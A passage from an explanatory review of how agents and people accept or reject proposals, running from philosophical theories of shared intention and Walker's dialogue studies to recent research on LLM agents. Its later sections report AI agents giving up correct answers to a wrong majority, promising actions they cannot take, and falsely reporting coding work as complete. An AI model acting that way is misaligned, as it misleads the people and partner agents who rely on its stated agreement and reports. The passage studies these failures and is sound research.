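Some models require acceptance only once, for the overall goal, and treat the steps as following from it. Walker attributes this view to Cohen and Levesque's 1991 paper and to a 1990 model by Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner. In Grosz and Sidner's model, observers may assume that a cooperative hearer has accepted a proposal unless she already intended the opposite. Assuming acceptance saves messages, and someone who agrees to furnish a house but rejects every rug is hardly cooperating. But Kim may share the goal and still know of a better rug, and assuming that she accepts loses the information that made her worth consulting. Smith and Cohen's later definitions avoid this problem by letting the hearer refuse any request.

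Grosz and Sidner's model was the first version of a theory called SharedPlans. It did without jointly held intentions, and covered only activities that break down directly into actions by single agents, according to Grosz and Kraus (1993), in *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities*. Levesque and colleagues object that it has the same weakness as the convoy, since an agent that privately discovers that the goal has been reached, or can't be, may leave without a word. Grosz and Kraus extended the theory to actions by whole groups and to work that a group contracts out. In the version described by Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, agents have a shared plan if:

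1. each intends that the group perform the action;
2. they mutually believe in a way of doing it, which may be incomplete;
3. they have individual or group plans for the parts;
4. they intend that whoever takes on a part succeed in it;
5. they are committed to deciding together on whatever is still missing.

The first condition distinguishes a team from people whose actions merely coincide. The philosopher John Searle imagined business-school graduates who have learned that they will help humanity by pursuing their selfish interests. They have a shared plan if they make a pact to do this, but not if each does it independently, even though the pact may not change what any of them does from day to day.

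None of the five conditions mentions acceptance, but the fifth gives it a role. Hunsberger and Zancanaro (2000), in *A Mechanism for Group Decision Making in Collaborative Activity*, point out that the theory requires a commitment to group decisions without specifying how the group should make them. Grosz and Hunsberger add two constraints. All members' intentions about the joint action must have the same content, since two people will not cook together if one intends to do so tonight at seven and the other tomorrow at nine. Members may also change these intentions only in line with a group decision, which the group can make by unanimous consent or by auction, for example. Once the group has given a task to one member, that member can decide alone how to do it. If Kim had the task of lighting the study, she could choose the lamp herself, whereas in Design-World she would have to propose it.

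Michael Bratman, one of the three designers of IRMA, holds that two people can share an intention without an agreement. They share one if each intends that they do something together, because of both their intentions and through plans that mesh, meaning that both plans can be carried out. If Kim plans to fill the last place in the study with her purple couch and Bill plans to put his green one there, their plans don't mesh, even if both want to furnish the room together. Bratman (2008) doubts that people who act together always have obligations to each other. He imagines two people who meet by chance in the street, walk together briefly and part. If they have made promises or come to rely on each other, ordinary morality explains what they owe each other.

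Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, thinks this leaves out something essential. Anyone can give up a personal intention at will. But if two people are walking to the shops together and one announces halfway that she is going no further, the other will feel that this wasn't hers alone to decide. Gilbert's explanation is that the two have a joint commitment, which arises when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other. Neither can then cancel it alone, and each owes it to the other to do their part.

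For Gilbert, the commitment can even outlast the intentions of the people who made it. In one of her examples, two hikers plan to climb to the top of a hill, and each secretly decides to go only halfway. She holds that they still share the intention to reach the top until they talk about it. In the theory of joint persistent goals they don't, because neither of them has the goal any more. Grosz and Hunsberger adopt Gilbert's obligations and her ban on withdrawing alone, but deliberately leave out the idea that a shared intention can outlast the individual ones, which doesn't fit their idea of a collective intention.

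| Account | Acceptance of the overall goal | Acceptance of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Design-World | Both agents start out with the goal | Required, whether stated or inferred |
| The 1990 version of SharedPlans | Required | Assumed by default |
| Joint persistent goals | The agents must mutually believe that both want it, and a request and confirmation can establish this | The hearer can refuse any request |
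| Later versions of SharedPlans | Usually by a group decision | Depends on how the group makes decisions |
| Meshing plans | Not required | Not required, but the plans must mesh |
| Joint commitment | Each must openly express readiness | A partner should not reject a reasonable proposal capriciously |

Gilbert's position on individual steps lies between Walker's and the older default. Gilbert would allow Kim to turn down the rug because she has a better one, but not without a reason. Walker's agents already meet this condition, since they always have a reason for rejecting a proposal.

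### Rowers, leaders, liars and a wage deal

Bratman takes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume the example of two men who row a boat together, "tho' they have never given promises to each other." If neither speaks, no one has proposed or accepted anything, yet they seem to be rowing together intentionally. A man who was only adjusting to the other's rhythm to get himself across would pull his oar in the same way, so the strokes alone don't show that either man has accepted anything. And if every coordinated movement counted as an implicit acceptance, no example could conflict with the rule that both must accept.

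Joint intentions can arise without a proposal. Levesque and colleagues expect mutual belief to come usually from messages, but they make an exception for people who are in each other's presence. The rowers can see each other and the far bank, and neither needs private information from the other to keep time. Kim and Bill, however, can't see each other's furniture. The acceptance rule therefore applies only to agents who learn of each other's options through messages.

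A leader who decides alone is a harder case. If the leader of a team assigns the rug to the study, the others are expected to plan around it, although none of them has accepted it. The usual reply is that they accepted the leader's authority earlier, and with it the decisions that follow. Grosz and Hunsberger give this reply, and add that even under a rigid chain of command, members have to adjust their own intentions to fit the leader's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, Gilbert similarly treats such authority as the product of a more basic shared activity. Bratman excludes the case by restricting his account to "duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors."

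The reply keeps the idea that commitment depends on consent but gives up the rule about options, since the members have consented to a procedure and not to the rug. A team can reasonably choose this arrangement. It gets something to rely on after a single message, but loses the check that each member would have made before accepting. If the leader assigns Kim a red lamp that she doesn't have, she will be reporting that the plan has failed instead of giving a reason not to adopt it. Losing that check matters most when the members know a lot that the leader doesn't.

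Suppose next that Kim accepts the rug with no intention of leaving room for it. Theorem 3 doesn't apply, because she is not sincere. Bill mistakenly believes that they have a joint goal. Levesque and colleagues draw the same conclusion for a partner who accepts but is suspicious of the other's goals. The rule makes acceptance a necessary condition for a joint intention, but not a sufficient one. Bill can't see whether Kim is sincere, but he can look for further evidence. Levesque and colleagues point out that contracts usually require concrete deliverables, and that treaties usually depend on each side being able to verify what the other does.

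Their theory explains only part of what has gone wrong, because Bill has a complaint against Kim as well as a false belief about her. Grosz and Hunsberger can account for the complaint because they distinguish the group's decision, which is a public fact, from the change each member must then make to its own intentions. If the group decides by unanimous consent, Kim's acceptance completes the decision and obliges her to leave room for the rug, but she doesn't. A program can therefore confirm a joint decision by checking that its partner has sent an acceptance, but that check doesn't establish what the partner intends.

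In the last case, both sides are sincere but disagree about why the deal is a good one. A union and a company agree on a pay rise of 3% a year for three years. The union accepts because it expects prices to rise by 1% a year, and the company accepts because it expects 6%. Each would reject the deal if it believed what the other believes. They have still agreed, because the rule requires them to accept an option and both accepted the same one. Bratman's account gives the same result because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't require people's motives or reasons to mesh.

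The disagreement matters when one side turns out to be wrong. Suppose prices rise by only 1% a year and the company regrets the deal. In the theory of joint persistent goals, losing a reason releases the partners only if it is the shared reason q and they mutually believe that it no longer holds. The company's forecast was private, so the company remains committed. If it wanted a way out, it should have proposed a deal that lapses when inflation falls below 2%, so that the union could consider that condition before accepting.

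## Acceptance and rejection that are never stated

Bill proposed his green rug, and Kim replied by proposing her lamp, without saying that she accepted the rug. Bill inferred that she had accepted it and recorded the rug as something they both intended. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, explains when a speaker can make this inference and why it is weaker than one based on a stated acceptance.

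### When moving on counts as agreement

Bill relies on two conventions. The first is that the recognised moment for objecting to a proposal or assertion is the turn straight after it, when the partner first has a chance to say what she thinks. Walker calls this turn the attitude locus. The second is the collaborative principle, which obliged Kim to use that turn to raise any disagreement she had detected. She talked about a lamp instead, so Bill concludes that she has no objection.

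Bill needs both conventions. If Kim could object at any time, he wouldn't know how long to wait before relying on the rug. If she had no duty to object, she might have let the proposal pass out of politeness or to keep her options open. Walker claims only that people appear to follow the principle in certain kinds of conversation, such as joint problem solving. A buyer who responds to the price of a used car by asking about its tyres, for example, hasn't agreed to pay that price.

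Even when both agents follow the principle, Bill's conclusion is only a default, which he can rely on until he gets evidence against it. Kim may have forgotten about a better rug, for example.

### "I understood" and "I agree"

The psychologists Clark and Schaefer proposed an influential account of how people add to their common ground, a process they call grounding. Traum (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, describes it in detail. One person presents an utterance, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. They have grounded it once both believe that the partner understood what the speaker meant, to a standard sufficient for their current purposes. Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence that a partner can give, from strongest to weakest:

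1. repeating all or part of the utterance word for word;
2. demonstrating what she took it to mean;
3. acknowledging it, with a nod or an "uh-huh";
4. starting on a relevant next contribution;
5. continuing to pay attention.

Kim's lamp proposal comes fourth on this list, so it is fairly weak evidence even that she understood. Clark and Schaefer call this stage "acceptance", but the partner accepts only that she has understood. Kim could understand that Bill wants the green rug in the study and still think it a bad idea. Walker objects that Clark and Schaefer don't separate understanding from agreement, and that they don't predict which purposes require stronger evidence.

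Clark and Schaefer's account also makes it hard to say where the process ends, because an acknowledgement is itself an utterance that the other person has to acknowledge, and so on. They suggest that each step needs weaker evidence than the last. Traum replies that this leaves it unclear whether anything is ever fully grounded, so a program can't use the account to decide what to do next. In his own model, a single acknowledgement from the partner is enough, although either side can reopen the matter for a short while to repair a misunderstanding. He treats agreeing to a proposal as separate from acknowledging it. In the freight-planning dialogues that Traum's group studied, coordinating understanding accounted for about half of all utterances.

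In one of Walker's examples, a radio host tells a caller that she can move some retirement savings "without penalty". She repeats "Without penalty," and he says "Right." Her repetition shows that she heard him. Under Walker's collaborative principle, he can also infer that she believes him, because she didn't object when she had the chance. In Walker's terms, the caller asserts understanding and only implies acceptance. The same is true when a listener says "uh-huh", paraphrases the speaker, or states a consequence of what the speaker said.

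### What the radio callers repeated

The caller's reply is a redundant utterance, since the host had just said the same thing. Walker collected 184 redundant utterances from the 55 dialogues in her radio corpus, which came from five hours of live broadcasts. She noted whether each one came directly after the partner's turn. The counts she prints add up to 174:

| Position | Repetitions | Paraphrases | Stated inferences |
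|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the partner's utterance | 54 | 15 | 24 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 43 | 32 |

The 93 utterances in the top row fall in the attitude locus, and most of them signal acceptance. They include nearly all the repetitions, but most paraphrases fall outside this locus. Some of those paraphrases elaborate the speaker's own point, such as "But separate it. I don't want it all in one." Other redundant utterances give a reason or consequence that the partner may not have in mind.

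Walker's best evidence that people recognise a moment for objecting is that speakers who queried something after that moment marked the query as out of place. Some of the repetitions and paraphrases ended on a high rising tone, which turns "Without penalty" into a question. Of the 27 redundant utterances with this tone, 24 came directly after the partner's turn. In one of the three that came later, the host interrupted a caller with "Oh hang in there my friend" before going back to query something the caller had said earlier.

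Acceptances were also significantly more likely than other redundant utterances to end with a fall to a middle pitch, which listeners associate with old or predictable information. Walker suggests that a listener may be able to recognise an acceptance by its sound, without working out how it relates logically to what came before. Agents that exchange text don't have this cue. If Kim types "Your green rug in the study", Bill would know she was querying the proposal only if she added a question mark.

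Walker admits that she can't fully explain why the callers repeat what the host says. Repetition shows that they heard correctly, but the broadcast was very clear, and she found no case of a caller mishearing him. Some callers may have been prompting him to say more. When one repeated his advice to put money into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, he told her what interest she could expect.

### Rejections that contradict nothing

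Earlier research suggested treating a reply as an acceptance if it starts a new topic or is consistent with the proposal or assertion, and as a rejection if it is inconsistent. To test this rule, Walker examined 43 acceptances and 31 rejections from the radio dialogues and from published examples. Of the rejections, 19 were of assertions and 12 were of proposals.

One exchange shows that the test fails. A says "There's a man in the garage," and B replies "There's something in the garage." B's reply follows logically from A's statement, since a man is something, yet B is plainly not agreeing that it's a man. An inconsistent reply therefore rejects the statement, but a consistent one may accept or reject it.

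Walker explains the reply as an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it. A speaker who uses a weaker term when a stronger one is available suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply, or that she doesn't know whether it does. "Kim ate some of the cookies" suggests that she didn't eat them all. In the same way, "something" suggests that B isn't prepared to say "a man".

This can't be the whole explanation, because people also accept a statement by repeating only part of it. If A says that Sue's house is on Chestnut Street and B answers "on Chestnut Street", B has said less than A but has agreed. B's answer signals agreement because it repeats the focus, the part of the sentence that carries its main point. The answer about the garage signals rejection because it keeps the rest of the sentence but replaces the focus, "a man", with something more general. Dropping the focus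 can also signal rejection. If A says "We bought these pajamas in New Orleans for me," B can disagree by repeating everything except "for me". Speakers often mark such rejections with a falling and then rising intonation, but Walker finds that this is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Offering an alternative can also imply a rejection. If A says "Let's buy some bananas" and B says "Let's buy some oranges," they could buy both, but B seems to be turning down the bananas. Walker made up this example, and she found no natural case of someone rejecting a proposal by implicature. In Design-World, Kim labels a counter-proposal as a rejection so that Bill doesn't have to work out whether her item is meant to go alongside his or replace it. Without the label, "let's use my lamp" and "let's use my couch" would have the same form, even though one may accept his proposal and the other reject it.

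Other indirect rejections depend on assumptions about how people form beliefs and intentions. We normally assume that people believe what we tell them, keep their beliefs and intentions unless something changes, and adopt a plan only if it seems worthwhile. A reply can cancel or conflict with any of these assumptions. Apart from the garage exchange, the examples below come from the radio programme.

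| How the speaker rejects | What the partner said | Reply | What the partner has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By implicature | There's a man in the garage | "There's something in the garage." | She won't commit herself to its being a man |
| By doubt | The fund will buy government securities for him | "I'm not so sure of that." | He doesn't believe the claim |
| By an earlier belief | The firm should already have sent a tax form | "I thought they would wait until the end of the 30 months." | He may still believe it |
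| By another authority | The host doubts the claim about the fund | "That's what they told me." | He trusts the fund's managers over the host |
| By judging the plan | Put the money in treasury notes | "I didn't think that was too wise." | The caller doesn't want this plan |
| By a rival plan | Cash in the insurance policy | "I was considering borrowing the money." | She still intends to borrow |

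Walker calls the rejections by doubt, earlier belief and authority epistemic rejections, and those in the last two rows deliberation rejections. The speakers who reported an earlier belief or a rival plan used the past tense, so their partners had to guess whether the speakers had since changed their minds. People also reject proposals more directly, by refusing ("Gee. Not at my age"), pointing out a bad consequence, or denying a precondition.

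The corpus is too small to show how common each type is, and Walker classified the examples herself. Trained coders later agreed poorly about acceptance and rejection in the furniture dialogues, so other readers might have classified some of her examples differently. But her argument against the simple test doesn't depend on the counts, because it requires only one clear rejection that is consistent with what it rejects.

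### Weak and strong mutual belief

Bill needs a way to record that Kim has probably accepted the rug without treating this as certain. Walker starts from David Lewis's idea that one shared event can support mutual belief. According to his schema, the members of a group mutually suppose that something is true if there is a situation S such that:

1. everyone in the group has reason to believe that S holds;
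2. S indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that S holds;
3. S indicates to everyone that the thing in question is true.

Here S is the conversation so far, and the proposition is that Kim accepts the rug. If she says "I accept the rug" and Bill hears her, all three conditions hold. If she instead moves on to the lamp, the first two still hold, because they both know what she said. The third is in doubt, because changing the subject indicates acceptance only if they both follow the collaborative principle.

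Walker therefore grades the evidence. When Bill proposes the rug, he makes five assumptions about Kim: that she is paying attention, hears him correctly, understands the proposal, draws the inferences he intended, and accepts. Each assumption has one of three strengths, depending on the evidence for it. A *hypothesis* is an expectation with little evidence. A *default* is something Bill infers from a general rule. *Linguistic* evidence, the strongest, comes directly from what Kim says. A conclusion that depends on several assumptions is only as strong as the weakest of them.

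Until Kim responds, all five assumptions are hypotheses. Her reply strengthens them by different amounts:

| Kim's reply | What her words show directly | What Bill infers by default |
|---|---|---|
| "Uh-huh" | Attention | Hearing, understanding, inference, acceptance |
| "Your green rug in the study" | Attention, hearing | Understanding, inference, acceptance |
| "So we'll use the rug you have for that room" | Attention, hearing, understanding | Inference, acceptance |
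| "Then we have three places left in there" | Attention, hearing, understanding, inference | Acceptance |
| "Let's put my green lamp in the study" | None of the five | All five |

In every row, acceptance is assumed by default. Even when Kim shows that she has understood the proposal about the rug and worked out what follows from it, she hasn't said that she wants the rug. Walker leaves statements such as "I agree" out of her analysis because she considers them straightforward, but by her definitions they would count as linguistic evidence of acceptance.

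The grades also explain how an indirect rejection can succeed. If Kim answers "I was going to use my purple rug," Bill infers that she still prefers the purple one, because people keep their intentions by default. His assumption that she accepts the green rug is still only a hypothesis, so the default overrides it. In some earlier theories, the speaker assumed acceptance by default as soon as he had spoken. That default would have conflicted with the one about Kim's intentions, with no way to choose between them.

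If Bill has only inferred Kim's acceptance and she says ten messages later that she has kept that place free for something else, he can drop the inference without thinking she broke her word. If she had stated her acceptance, he would have reason to ask what had changed. He should also want a stated acceptance before doing anything hard to undo, such as selling his other rugs.

Partial agreement is harder to represent. The two people discussing the garage agree that something is in it, but Walker's model records this only as a hypothesis until A responds, even though A has already said something that implies it. She suggests two repairs but doesn't choose between them.

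### A lost message looks like assent

So far, Bill and Kim have received every message. If Kim's objection gets lost, Bill sees exactly what he would see if she had no objection. If his proposal gets lost, she can't object to it and may go on to propose her lamp. In both cases Lewis's first condition fails, because one of them doesn't know what the other said.

Suppose that one message in twenty is lost at random, that Kim would object to one proposal in five, and that Bill treats silence as acceptance. Of 10,000 proposals, 500 never reach Kim. She has no objection to 7,600 of the remaining 9,500 and objects to 1,900, but 95 of those objections are lost. Bill therefore hears nothing in 8,195 cases and wrongly infers acceptance in 595 of them, or about 7%, including the 500 in which Kim never saw the proposal.

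If Kim has to answer yes or no, Bill no longer mistakes a lost message for agreement. He gets no answer to 975 of the 10,000 proposals and has to ask again. Requiring an answer is worthwhile if false agreements would cause more trouble than the extra messages.

Computer networks usually handle lost messages this way. Traum explains that the sender treats a packet as received only when an acknowledgement comes back, and otherwise resends it. To reduce the number of messages, the receiver can attach the acknowledgement to the next packet it was already going to send. Since packets are numbered, the sender knows which one the acknowledgement refers to, whereas an "uh-huh" in conversation could refer to any of several remarks. Kim could likewise attach the number of Bill's proposal to her message about the lamp. Bill would then know that the rug proposal had reached her, and could again infer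 from her lack of objection that she accepts it.

Designers of language-model teams often neglect this problem. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a widespread "perfect-colleague assumption" that other agents give correct and complete information and reply promptly. Its benchmark drops this assumption. In some tasks, a colleague misses a request, and the main agent has to keep track of what it is still waiting for.

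### The two generals

Acknowledgements reduce the chance of a misunderstanding but can't eliminate it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows why with a problem that Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. They win if both attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

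General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn," and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether his own reply had arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack:

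1. With no messages delivered, B doesn't know about the plan, so the generals can't coordinate.
2. Assume that *k* messages are not enough, and suppose that some plan works with *k* + 1.
3. Whoever sends the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The plan guarantees that if one general attacks, the other does too. The receiver must therefore attack even if the last message doesn't arrive.
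5. The last message then makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough. This contradicts the assumption in step 2.

The argument applies even if every messenger gets through, because the generals can't be sure of it. Each delivery adds only one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows about the plan, and after the second, A knows that B knows. Guaranteeing a joint attack requires common knowledge, which includes every level. *Common knowledge revisited* states that any procedure that guarantees the generals never attack separately also guarantees that they never attack at all. Joint persistent goals raise the same difficulty because they require mutual belief, so Smith and Cohen's successors assumed a reliable channel.

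In practice, agents can accept a small chance of error. Suppose that the generals gain 1 point for a victory, lose 100 for a lone attack, and score 0 for staying in camp. A sends a messenger, who has a 10% chance of being caught, and attacks at dawn regardless. B attacks if he gets the message. This plan scores an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points, so they should stay in camp. If A sends three messengers by separate routes, the chance that none arrives is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The average score rises to 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about 0.9, so they should attack even though A still can't be certain that B will join him.

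The calculation assumes that the messengers succeed or fail independently. If all three took the same road, one ambush could stop them all. Likewise, sending a message three times over a broken connection does not make it more likely to arrive.

Many tasks also require less strict coordination than the generals' attack. Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge, which agents can often attain, for actions that everyone will carry out eventually or within a fixed period. Kim and Bill don't have to commit to the rug at the same instant, so if her acceptance arrives a minute late, they are only delayed by a minute.

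### Language models that agree too readily

Even on a perfect channel, Bill's inference fails if his partner doesn't object when it should. Language-model agents often fail to object, and they may also assume agreement that their partner never gave. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) reports a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models were 77.5% less likely than people to include grounding acts in a conversation. The models often presumed common ground instead of establishing it.

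*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether personal assistants can tell an accepted proposal from one that the user ignored. In one scenario, the assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the conversation and moves on without responding in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. The researchers built 160 such scenarios and tested four models with several memory systems. The best combinations of model and memory system handled both versions correctly in only 23% of pairs.

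This score also penalizes an assistant for asking unnecessarily about something the user has already accepted, so the researchers separately measured how often assistants acted on a proposal that the user had ignored. With one memory system, a Qwen model did so 26% of the time. The figure rose to 53% when the researchers gave the model the text of the assistant's earlier proposals without saying whether the user had accepted them.

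Walker's convention might count the user's moving on as acceptance, but the collaborative principle doesn't clearly apply here, because someone who asks an assistant for help hasn't agreed to check every suggestion it makes. Even if the principle did apply, the user would have accepted only by default, and a memory entry that reads like an instruction no longer shows that. Adding the status of each proposal raised the Qwen model's score from 9% to 34% and a DeepSeek model's from 7% to 41%, but a Gemini model stayed near zero, so recording the grade of an agreement helps only if the model uses it. These were mostly small, inexpensive models, and the rates may differ for the strongest ones.

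Agents can also give up a correct objection. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), three agents answered medical exam questions separately, read a report that combined their analyses, and then voted again. When only one agent had the right answer and the other two agreed on a wrong one, the lone agent switched to the wrong answer in 59–72% of cases. On the American exam questions, unanimous final answers were correct 81–94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% if they had begun with a two-to-one split. The final votes looked the same in both cases, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the votes from before the discussion to decide which answers a doctor should check.

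The reasons agents give way are harder to establish. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) attributes some early agreement on wrong conclusions to sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement ahead of accuracy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found little sign of it. Of 456 records of communication failures, 156 involved weak reasoning or evidence that nobody challenged adequately, but only one was labelled "sycophancy". The two findings are easier to reconcile if sycophancy is hard to recognise in a transcript, since an agent that defers to its partner may write the same reply as one that fails to notice a mistake.

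Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the models' internal activity instead. They asked each model to complete a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted partners then gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. The models switched to the wrong answer on 8% to 90% of questions, depending on the model. Nobody mentioned the fact needed to reach the right answer, which in this example is that the country is Spain. The researchers used a technique that translates internal activity into words to check whether this fact was still present as the model gave in.

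In three of the four models, the missing fact appeared among the 100 highest-ranked words more often than an unrelated one, by 85 percentage points in one Qwen model and by 22 and 24 points in the other two. In the fourth, a Llama model, the difference was only 3 points. These results show that a model's stated agreement can leave out information that counts against it. They don't show that the models secretly believed their first answer, because the fact remained detectable when the researchers hid that answer. A model can therefore work out the fact from the question alone while stating what the majority said. Hiding the first answer also made one Qwen model give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, so it may help to have an agent record its view and keep that record visible to it.

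Agreement can also be short-lived. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) warns that two agents may give the same answer by coincidence and then diverge as they continue reasoning. A system that stops as soon as its agents agree can't distinguish a coincidental match from a settled decision.

### Agreeing and then doing something else

If Bill's partner states its acceptance, he doesn't risk misreading silence, but the partner may still be unable to do what it agreed to. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." In the basic test, the chatbot had no tools and would not run again until the user wrote to it. Four small open models promised something they couldn't do, or claimed to have done it already, in 45.9% of their responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, but it also judged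 the responses, including its own.

Telling the small models that they couldn't act between messages cut their failures nearly in half. This instruction didn't help when a scheduling tool was available, because the models could then keep their promises by calling the tool. All five models sometimes promised to do something and then didn't make the necessary call. To tell whether a model will act on its promise, a partner program should check for the tool call as well as the words.

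Coding agents have a similar problem with promises to each other. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents add different features to the same program. They can exchange messages but can't see each other's work. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. The researchers read 50 failures to find the main cause of each. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner weren't doing that work. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26% came from failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

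In one broken promise, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 of a file and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the combined program. Its partner had received a clear acceptance and a report of completion but could verify neither. In another failure, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply. Both agents carried on, possibly with incompatible assumptions.

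In some of the successful runs, by contrast, both agents explicitly confirmed who would do what, and in others they agreed on exactly which lines each would edit, but both behaviours were rare. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should go further and paste the relevant code into their messages, so that a partner can check a commitment before relying on it.

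## What must be shared before an agreement is a good one

Two agents can agree on a plan, carry it out exactly and still fail at their task. Zhu and colleagues deliberately produced such failures with their two Minecraft agents, A and B. Only B knows which agent has to craft the table. A proposes a division of work, B answers, and A revises its proposal to fit the answer. In 480 trials with a DeepSeek model, the researchers replaced B's answer with one that assigned the crafting to the wrong agent. The agents settled on a plan in 403 trials, and each time they completed it and delivered the table to the right place. None of the trials counted as a success, because the wrong agent had made the table.

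Two agents commit to a plan when both accept it, but whether the plan is right depends on what they knew at the time.

### The one-half bound

Without a message from B, A succeeds at most half of the time if the job is equally likely to be B's (so A should hand over planks) or its own (so A should hand over a finished table). The proof starts from the fact that A sees the same order either way. Whatever rule A follows, it therefore hands over planks with the same probability in both situations, say p, and a finished table with the same probability in both, say q. It succeeds with probability p when the job is B's and q when the job is its own. On average, its chance of success is:

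```
½p + ½q = ½(p + q) ≤ ½
```

The last step holds because A can't do both, so p and q add up to at most 1. Always handing over planks succeeds half the time, as does tossing a coin, and a more capable model does no better.

The proof assumes that the two situations are equally likely and that no single action suits both. If crafting is B's job 80% of the time, A can succeed 80% of the time by always handing over planks. If the task allowed A to hand over planks and a finished table together, A would never fail. With four equally likely situations that each call for a different action, A can succeed at most a quarter of the time.

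Zhu and colleagues measured the effect with a small model trained for the task. The model succeeded in 50% of 240 trials when A planned alone, in 100% when B answered correctly, and in none when the researchers replaced B's answer with the wrong one. An agent can also do worse than the bound. In a related test on eight kinds of task, the DeepSeek model succeeded 40.1% of the time without its partner's message, because it failed to produce a usable plan in 165 of 960 trials.

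B doesn't have to tell A everything it sees, because a single yes or no would distinguish the two situations. Likewise, Bill can decide about his green rug without a list of all Kim's furniture, as long as he learns whether she has a better rug.

### What a message format preserves

Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements for communication. The message format must preserve the information the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant evidence (selection), and the receiver must use it correctly (utilization).

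To tell the kinds of failure apart, they generated artificial cases from known probabilities. They could then calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to the outcome given all the evidence, and compare the agents' predictions with it. They scored predictions by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. A correct prediction made with certainty scores 0, a 50–50 guess scores 0.693, and a confident mistake scores far worse.

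Suppose that the agents send each other only their own estimates of the probability. Even if every estimate is correct, the format may lose information. Chu and Shen define the loss as follows:

```
Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P)
```

Y is the outcome, S is what all the agents can see, U is their private evidence, and P is the set of correct estimates. H is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, which equals the lowest achievable average log loss. I is the information about the outcome that the evidence still holds once the estimates are known. In the connector example, both agents report 50% whatever they see. Their estimates leave a loss of 0.693 and their evidence would leave none, so sharing only estimates raises the loss by 0.693.

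Sometimes agents need to share only their estimates, not the readings behind them. In the monitoring task, three agents each read their own sensor, which is right 70% of the time, and all of them see the result of a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time, the prior chance of a fault is 50%, and the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1, and each sensor multiplies them by 7/3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%, the same result an agent would get from seeing every reading.

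This correction works because the sensors err independently. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, reported estimates accurate enough for the correction to recover the right answer for all 32 combinations of readings. The correction's average loss was 0.440, compared with 0.514 for averaging the estimates and 0.560 for combining them without removing the repeated inspection.

When the answer depends on how the agents' facts fit together, no such correction exists. In the compatibility task, one agent knows the connector, capacity and temperature range that a customer needs, and the other knows what the product offers. Combining their estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, whereas forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right estimates, so the errors came from the format. Chu and Shen also built nine versions of another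 task that lose different amounts of information. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty was always within 0.020 of the predicted loss.

### Choosing the evidence and using it

A format that can carry the evidence helps only if the sender includes the evidence. In the lookup task, one agent knows an error code and the other has a manual that lists, for each of 16 or 64 codes, whether the machine needs servicing. If the manual's owner must speak first, its message has to grow in proportion to the manual. If the other agent speaks first, it can identify one of 64 codes with 6 bits, and the manual's owner can answer with one more.

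When messages were limited to 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases with both Qwen models, compared with 74 when the agent sent as much of the manual as would fit. The advantage of asking first disappeared when both agents could see the code from the start, and also when a program compressed the whole manual to fit in the message.

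Chu and Shen traced mistakes to their source by checking which facts had arrived. In the compatibility task, discussion led to seven errors with the larger Qwen model. Each time, the messages lacked a necessary fact, and the same model answered correctly when it received every fact. The discussion rules were partly responsible, because they advised the first speaker to send at most two facts when it had three relevant ones.

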